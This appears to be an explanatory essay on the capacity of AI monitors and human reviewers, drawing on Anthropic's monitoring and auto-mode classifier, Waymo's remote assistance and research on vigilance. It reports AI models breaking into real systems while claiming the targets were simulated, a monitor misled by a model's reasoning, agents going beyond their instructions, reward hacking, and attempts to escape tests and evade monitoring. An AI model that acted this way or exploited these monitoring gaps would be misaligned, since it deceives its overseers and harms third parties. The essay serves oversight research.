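Anthropic reads some of its internal traffic in full and samples the rest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August 2026 description of two monitors that review transcripts afterwards. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the model wrote, while the other runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads what the model received. The last column of the table shows how many violations must occur before a monitor has at least an even chance of catching one, assuming it detects 90 percent of those it reads.

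| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Violations before an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% | 1 |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 16 |
| Possibly consequential actions in the most common coding agents | Input and output | 25% | 3 |
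| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | 385 |
| All traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,851 |

The Opus 4.8 monitor also reads everything that the Opus 4.6 monitor flags. A further stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. People are therefore likely to notice an agent that repeatedly misbehaves in ordinary coding work, but will probably miss one that misbehaves once in less common traffic.

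Anthropic argues in the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* that AI review with people handling the alarms can be enough for harm that people can still reverse. A model inclined to cause such harm would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would fall in monitored traffic, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff could then prevent the worst of the harm. The table supports this for the most closely monitored traffic. But the argument assumes that missing one attempt doesn't make a monitor more likely to miss the next, and this assumption fails if the monitor misses every attempt for the same reason.

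Raising the sampling rate does not help if the monitor is not running where the trouble occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered evaluations, where the four break-ins it later disclosed took place. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, an automated system reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

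### Auto mode: a check before the action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, the company began making auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or refuses these actions in the user's place, the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

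Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and launching further agents. The classifier first makes a quick pass that outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, the classifier runs again, with lengthy reasoning before the decision.

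The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data irreversibly, send private data outside, weaken security or bypass review. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may want old versions of the code deleted from one computer but not from the server shared with colleagues. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of chips.

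When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is present. These limits matter because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

In Anthropic's tests, the second pass sharply reduced the number of harmless actions blocked but let more dangerous ones through. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and both passes together blocked 0.4 percent. The miss rate rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true rate for both passes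 could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting invented attacks into real coding transcripts. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

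The result on the unseen attacks is good evidence that the classifier improved in general, rather than just learning Apollo's examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the 7 percent doesn't estimate how much danger gets through in ordinary use. In an experiment by Anthropic, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

### How many alarms people have to read

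Auto mode can tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent because the agent handles most false alarms itself by trying another approach. If every alarm went to a person, the same rate would take up a great deal of staff time.

Suppose that 10 of the service's 10 million monthly transcripts are seriously harmful. The monitor catches 90 percent of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, so each month it flags 9 harmful transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing these flags takes people about 1,670 hours. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, despite the low false alarm rate, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by a million to one.

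| False alarm rate | Flags a month | Harmful transcripts among them | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9 | 16,670 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1,670 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 170 | 1 |

A tenfold change in the false alarm rate changes the number of reviewers needed tenfold, but the catch rate has almost no effect on the workload. If the catch rate fell from 90 to 50 percent, reviewers would still have about 10,000 flags to read, but they would find five harmful transcripts instead of nine. This gives whoever sets the monitor's threshold a bad incentive, because false alarms cost money every day, while a company may never learn about the harmful transcripts the monitor misses.

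Anthropic's offline monitoring involves this trade-off. According to thezvi, its second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. In the example, such a filter would cut 10,000 false alarms to 54. If it also dropped five of the nine flagged harmful transcripts, people could review the remaining 58 flags in ten hours a month, but they would find only four of the ten harmful transcripts. The developer could use some of the time saved to check the filter. Reading 500 of the discarded flags would take 83 hours and have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of the five dropped transcripts.

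People can also dismiss a real alarm. Automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, but some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Such errors are hard to notice because so few alarms are real. In the example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

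### When monitor and model share a flaw

An AI monitor often comes from the same developer as the agent it checks, and may be the same model. If training has given both the same weakness, the monitor will tend to miss the agent's resulting mistakes. If a model were deliberately working against its developer, a copy of it serving as the monitor might not report that behavior.

The most serious of Anthropic's 2026 break-ins shows how a monitor can fail, although the monitor and the agent were different Claude models. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

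Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught this and two of the other break-ins. In one of those two, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise. In the other, an unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |
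| Auto mode, which does not see the reasoning | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Cyber classifiers for public models | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |

Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did. The monitor accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and so treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

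The company also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results from the incident, without anything that came before them. These copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real, so the model judged the evidence better when it had not first read its own long argument that they weren't. The problem seems to have come more from what the monitor read than from which model did the monitoring. A monitor from another developer might have accepted the same argument.

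Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. The offline monitor caught the research model's break-in only because the model had written in its reasoning that it was causing harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, and auto mode blocked very little, perhaps because the actions looked like an ordinary security exercise. A developer therefore has good reason to run one monitor with access to the reasoning and one without.

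The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three sessions, since a single flag is enough to end one. But they would have done so because they block offensive security work in general, including legitimate exercises. Their false alarm rate in this kind of work is therefore very high, which is why Anthropic leaves them off during such tests.

### How much a second monitor adds

The most obvious way to address shared flaws is to run several different monitors. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team has said that the company checks every transcript several times with different monitors, including older models. An older model is less likely to share a hidden aim that first appeared in a newer one, but it may also understand less of what a more capable agent is doing.

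A second monitor adds less if it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose each misses 10 percent of harmful transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared flaw, both always miss the same 5 percent of harmful transcripts. If their other misses are independent, the two together miss about 5.3 percent. A third monitor with the same flaw lowers this only to about 5.0 percent, and adding more like it can't bring the figure below 5 percent.

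A second monitor adds its own false alarms. If people read every transcript that either monitor flags, and the false alarms rarely overlap, review time rises from 1,670 hours to about 3,330. Reading only the transcripts that both flag would save time but miss more harm. It would also lose the benefit of using different monitors, because in a case like Mythos 5's, only one of them may flag the transcript. Where the possible harm is irreversible, a flag from either monitor should be enough to bring in a person.

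Another reply is to block actions as they happen. This lets a correct judgment by the monitor prevent harm instead of just recording it, though the monitor's judgment is still as flawed as before. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to leave a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is stricter than auto mode, which lets the agent try something else after being blocked. Mythos 5 often did this when Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with auto mode on, although its attempts were fairly simple and the company thinks auto mode would mostly have stopped it.

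Anthropic reports that the new classifier reliably catches the behaviour in the break-ins. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the company built the classifier to detect that kind of behaviour after the incidents came to light. A harder test would use attacks that its designers had not seen, as Apollo did with auto mode. Someone from METR tried this on Anthropic's offline monitoring for three weeks in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

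### Checking the cases that no monitor flagged

People can also read a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor flagged. This is the only reply that does not depend on another AI system's judgment, but it works only for fairly common failures.

In the example, the monitor misses one harmful transcript among 10 million. A person who reads 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If all 1,000 are harmless, the reader can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the unflagged transcripts are harmful, which could still mean 30,000 a month. Random reading would quickly reveal that a monitor ignores a whole category of common misconduct, but it would almost never find a single disastrous transcript.

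Sorting deployments by what they can do makes the same review effort far more productive. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million transcripts come from agents whose actions are irreversible and far-reaching, and the missed case is among them. One person can read 1,000 of these transcripts in about a month, which gives them a 10 percent chance of finding the missed case. If a similar case gets through every month, the reader has a better than even chance of finding at least one within seven months. Reviewers should read these transcripts without seeing the monitor's score, and preferably read the actions before the model's reasoning, since that reasoning can mislead a person as well as a monitor.

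Testers can measure the miss rate directly by planting transcripts they know to be harmful. If the monitor catches 270 out of 300, its catch rate on these cases is 90 percent, give or take about 3 points. The same transcripts can test the people who handle the alarms, because each planted case that a reviewer dismisses is a known mistake. But planted cases can cover only the kinds of harm testers have thought of. Before the break-ins, for example, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

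A regulator could test a developer's monitor with planted cases, without reading the developer's ordinary traffic. The AI Office could have independent experts write the 300 transcripts and keep them secret until the monitor had processed them. It could then ask which ones the monitor flagged, how long each took to reach a person and what that person decided. At half an hour per case, checking the answers would take 150 hours, about a month's work for one of the office's 71 enforcers.

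## The case for more reviewers or fewer deployments

An AI monitor reduces the number of people a service needs to read transcripts, but that number still grows with traffic. In the earlier example, 11 reviewers could handle the flags from 10 million transcripts a month. At the same false alarm rate, 100 million transcripts a month would take about 111 reviewers.

Supporters of the fifth view argue that below some level of staffing, reviewers fall behind or stop checking carefully, and no method of choosing cases or sorting alarms can make up for that. An organisation must then either hire more reviewers as its use of AI grows or limit that use to what its reviewers can handle.

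### Staffing targets and growing workloads

Lawfare reported that Pour Demain set a target of at least 160 AI Office staff by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more, with at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Whether such a target is high enough depends on how fast the work grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026) defines the workload as the number of items that need review multiplied by the time each one takes. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage a year and the institution adds a fixed number of reviewers a year, the workload eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was initially. With growth of 30 percent a year and no further hiring, doubling the staff once delays that point by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the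 workload delays it by only 11.4 years.

By the same arithmetic, increasing the number of enforcers from the current 71 to 160 would keep up with 30 percent annual growth in work for about three years, or with annual doubling for 14 months. The AI Office's own work depends mainly on the numbers of developers and models, which probably grow much more slowly than the number of agents. With about 30 developers, 160 people would be about five per developer, which is a plausible size for the job. But no realistic hiring plan can keep pace with work that grows with the number of transcripts.

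Naito therefore prefers to limit growth in the workload. The proposal is for institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Under Naito's scheme, the office would score each application by countable features such as claims, pages and cited references, and admit applications until their total score reached a cap. Later applications could enter by another route, for example after a waiting period tied to the applicant's identity.

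In simulations with assumed growth rates, this scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding staff alone. That advantage disappears in most of the simulations if the scheme's effect wears off within about six years, and Naito describes the scheme as a way to gain time. Nobody has calibrated the model on a real institution. A company that runs its own agents has an easier problem than a patent office because it decides how many agents to start.

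### A maximum load for each reviewer

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, with separate limits for each level of risk. If the load exceeds a limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To detect overload early, the organisation would track how long requests have been waiting, how many approvals each reviewer gives an hour, how long they spend on each, and how often they catch errors that testers have planted.

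In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) make a related demand but give no figure. They want any duty to oversee agents to come with dedicated time, training and staff, and with the authority to halt an agent or revoke its credentials. Otherwise, they argue, the organisation adds oversight to somebody's full workload and blames that person when an agent fails. They think developers also have to make agents' work easier to inspect, because more supervision by users is not enough.

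In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to show why limiting how many actions a reviewer sees could make a system safer. A program scores 125 actions by coding agents and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer, who judges the first 25 perfectly. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each case, to a minimum of 20 percent. When the program sends every action to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones get through. That falls to 42 percent when it sends only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, because the reviewer is less tired when the dangerous ones arrive.

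This result follows from the assumed rate of tiring, which Turan did not measure in people. The simulation also allows every action the reviewer does not see. Under Reid and colleagues' cap, actions above the limit can wait, so the cap causes delays instead of unreviewed actions.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one operator can supervise. It equals the time a machine runs unattended plus the time it then needs attention, all divided by the time it needs attention. Suppose a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes, then its supervisor spends 5 minutes checking the result and giving the next instruction. The fan-out is (20 + 5) / 5 = 5, because the supervisor can attend to four other agents during the 20 minutes the first works alone.

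| Situation | Minutes unattended | Minutes of attention | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a careful supervisor | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Same agent, supervisor only glances at the result | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Better agent that works longer, same time to check | 60 | 5 | 13 |
| Better agent that works longer, three times as much to check | 60 | 15 | 5 |

A high fan-out can therefore mean that the agents are good or that the supervision is careless, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Better agents do not raise the fan-out if the time needed to check their work grows as fast as the work. The formula also gives only an upper limit. For example, if the supervisor needs 2 minutes to recall what each agent was doing, the fan-out in the first row drops from 5 to 3.9.

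Checking agents' work can take longer than the work itself. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the agents took ten minutes, the fan-out would be 1.3, and the supervisor could probably have looked up the answer in no more time than it took to check theirs.

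Most supervisors would check only the answer, which is much faster but can miss serious errors. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By luck, the result fell within the accepted range, and the researchers noticed the fault only when they went through the agent's steps.

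### Why busy reviewers answer late

Two agents may need help at once, and one then has to wait. Fan-out leaves out this wait because it is based on agents taking turns. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly waits grow as a reviewer gets busier.

In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order. Let *S* be the average time a review takes, *ρ* the share of the reviewer's time that reviews fill, and *T* the average time from a request's arrival to its answer. A new request has an average of *ρT*/*S* requests ahead of it, each taking time *S*, so it waits *ρT* on average before its own review begins. So *T* = *S* + *ρT*, which gives *T* = *S* / (1 − *ρ*).

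| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer, in review times | If a review takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

A reviewer who is busy 95 percent of the time handles almost twice as many cases as one who is busy half the time, but each case takes ten times as long from arrival to decision. Cases wait because a reviewer cannot use spare time in a quiet hour to handle cases that arrive in a later, busy one. However, a manager looking for savings sees a reviewer who is idle half the day as an obvious position to cut.

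Large teams do much better. If 70 reviewers share one queue and are each busy 95 percent of the time, the average request takes only about 1.2 times as long as the review itself, including the wait, because a reviewer usually becomes free soon. But every reviewer must be able to take any request. This works better for short, standard questions than for requests from a programmer's agents, since a colleague would first have to learn about the project.

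### Seventy assistants for three thousand robotaxis

Robotaxis are the best-known case of a few people supporting many AI systems. The cars drive themselves and request help from a person when they are unsure. Waymo, the leading American operator, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants answer questions rather than watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice.

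The cars evidently need little help on an ordinary day. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants have less than two minutes for the average ride. The time they actually spend may be far lower. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven American companies that develop self-driving vehicles, all of which refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how busy the assistants are or how large a surge they could absorb. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

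This arrangement also relies on the car to detect when it needs help, and AI agents often don't detect when they do. In the break-ins described earlier, the Claude models went ahead without asking anyone, so a team that only answered questions would not have received any.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

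Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and in over 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The lights had begun to fail around noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual level until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

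Waymo has not published the number of requests, but invented figures show how a team with spare capacity can become overwhelmed. Suppose a car normally runs for an hour between requests and each answer takes a minute. The fan-out is 61, and 70 assistants with 3,000 cars are busy about 70 percent of the time. Then 800 of the cars enter a blackout and need help every ten minutes. Their fan-out falls to 11, so they need 73 assistants, and the other 2,200 cars need another 36. With 70 assistants on duty, the average request takes more than ten minutes, and about half of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. A team of 120 would have prevented nearly all the waiting, but its members would be idle more than half the time on a normal day.

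The simple queueing model fails here because it assumes that requests arrive independently. A blackout affects hundreds of cars at once, and according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Thousands of AI agents running on one model may likewise all ask for help in the same minute if a service they all use goes down.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait in a queue. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. The agency warns that its records are incomplete because staff had more urgent work than reporting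 robotaxi incidents. It wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppages an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, Fortune (2025) reports. Missy Cummings of George Mason University thought the stoppages showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

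Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to human assistants. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights, and it receives an alert when such requests suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described more training for hotline staff but would not say when it would have more capacity to respond, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Reducing requests may well be right, since the cars evidently handle most junctions with dark traffic lights correctly. But Waymo has not disclosed how many of the 7,000 crossings an assistant had confirmed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the extra requests improved safety.

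### Anthropic's month-long freeze

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its own work to what its reviewers could handle. The company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and faulty environments accumulated faster than staff could remove or repair them. Some let a model earn a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

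For about a month starting in April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used to train its production models. During that time, staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the teams that had made the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and returned them to training only after fixing them.

A later experiment suggests that the faults mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to reward it. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as severe in the same simulations.

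The freeze is good evidence that a leading developer can stop for a month when review falls behind. It gave staff time to clear a backlog and improve how they review, though some flawed environments still got past the new checks. It is not evidence about pausing deployments, because Anthropic could freeze its training environments without interrupting service to customers.

From April, the company also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, where it was short of staff, and paused most new product features until teams had met set goals. A firm with many engineers can reassign some of them much faster than it can recruit, but a public regulator seldom has that option.

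Anthropic made all these decisions itself, and no outside body could have required them. A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind competitors that don't. Anthropic accepts that slowing the whole industry would take both coordination with governments and rules that outsiders can verify.

### What limits and hiring cost

The most obvious drawback of limiting AI use to review capacity is delay. If an agent drafts replies to patients' questions and has to wait two days for a reviewer, some patients get worse care than they would from an unreviewed reply. Pausing itself can also be dangerous. Under a review cap, an agent has to wait when no person is available. Waymo's cars did this, and one of them held up an ambulance.

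This is a good argument against stopping agents halfway through a task, but it matters less for a cap on new launches. If Waymo had stopped accepting passengers when requests first surged, fewer cars would have been on the road an hour later. An organisation can stop launching agents once its reviewers are, say, 80 percent busy, and let the agents already running finish their work. It can also apply the cap only to agents whose actions are irreversible or far-reaching, so that a shortage of reviewers does not delay harmless work.

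Hiring is slow, especially in government. Transformer reported that the AI Office was offering salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the process takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs before it ends. The office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser about nine months after applications had closed.

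Some of these obstacles are a matter of policy. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but does not enforce a law, can pay more than usual civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. It grew to about 250 people, including around 90 technical staff, within two years of its launch in 2023. The EU could relax its own rules, but it would still compete with AI companies for the same people.

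Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes nearly five employees who each work 35 hours a week. It takes more if the employer enforces breaks and rotates staff between tasks to limit fatigue, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

A legal minimum ratio would be simple to enforce, but it would become outdated as systems improve. In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that required at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 assistants on duty in February 2026 instead of 70. Most of them would have had almost nothing to do, and the rule sets no time limit for answering requests. A regulator could instead require a company to answer nearly all requests within a set time, even during a surge, and test this with unannounced drills. The company could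 meet the standard by hiring people, running fewer cars or building cars that need less help. The standard would also have to include a check on the quality of the answers, because otherwise the company could meet it by approving every request.

More staff also achieve little if each review is poor. An inspectorate with 250 reviewers who notice 20 percent of the violations in the cases they review finds only as many as one with 100 reviewers who notice half. Markey's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that asked for help near a school bus that had its stop sign out. An assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus.

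## Does human judgment hold up as the volume grows?

The views that rely on more reviewers and those that rely on people handling an AI monitor's alarms both assume that people will usually recognise a harmful case when they read it. In the earlier example, an AI monitor flagged 9 harmful transcripts a month among about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who recognise 90 percent of harmful transcripts would find 8 of the 9, but reviewers who recognise 14 percent would find about one. If a second team with the same 14 percent rate reread every flagged transcript, the two teams together would still find only two or three.

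Inspectors and auditors depend on judgment too, but they examine a few cases at length. Someone who handles alarms or approves an agent's actions may make hundreds of decisions a day, and the evidence on this kind of work is much less encouraging.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

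Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5 percent, so the two tended to miss the same ones. Adding a tester's judgment to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

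Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, it is the smaller part of the problem, because testers approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands when they had barely started. Their early errors conflict with the assumption in Turan's simulation, described earlier, that a reviewer begins the day perfect and then tires.

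The experiment may well understate what users can do. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to make auto mode the default, and it reported no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands. But to match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and having something to lose may not make that much difference.

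Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The people in this comparison were doing their own work, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier tasks.

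### What users approve and what they reject

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, 62 percent had switched off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

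*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the command. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

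When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 percent of the time, so they evidently read some of what agents show them. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how often they would notice a dangerous plan.

### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists have studied lapses of this kind since the Royal Air Force asked for help with long watches. Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours and report the signals they saw. In results published from 1948, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more gradually. Later experiments have repeatedly found such a decline, but it is far too small to explain a catch rate of 13.6 percent.

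The rarity of the target seems to matter more. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task. People's miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancer is rare in that work, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

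People miss an even larger share of targets when the targets are extremely rare. In a game where players searched for illegal items, they spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the earlier example, about one flag in 1,100 was correct, or 0.09 percent. If reviewers did as badly as the players did on the rarest items, they would find two or three of the nine harmful transcripts. This is a rough estimate, because a monitor can point a reviewer to the suspicious step, while the players had to search the whole picture.

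Some of these misses are mistaken key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom see a target start answering too fast, and that many misses disappear when they can correct their last answer. An approval tool could similarly hold a risky command for a few seconds so that the user can take back a hasty approval, though this would not help a user who never read the command.

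### Food inspectors late in the day

Judgment seems to decline less among inspectors who examine fewer cases at greater length. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited fewer violations after spending more of the day inspecting, and when a visit might run past their usual finishing time.

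An earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), estimated that inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations with each further inspection in the day, and about 5 percent fewer on visits that could prolong the shift. The researchers checked that this was not because inspectors left the cleaner places until last. Food Safety Magazine's *Research* (2018) gives an average of 2.4 violations per inspection, so moving an inspection one place later in the day means about one fewer citation in every 13 visits. By the fifth inspection, citations are about 12 percent lower than at the first.

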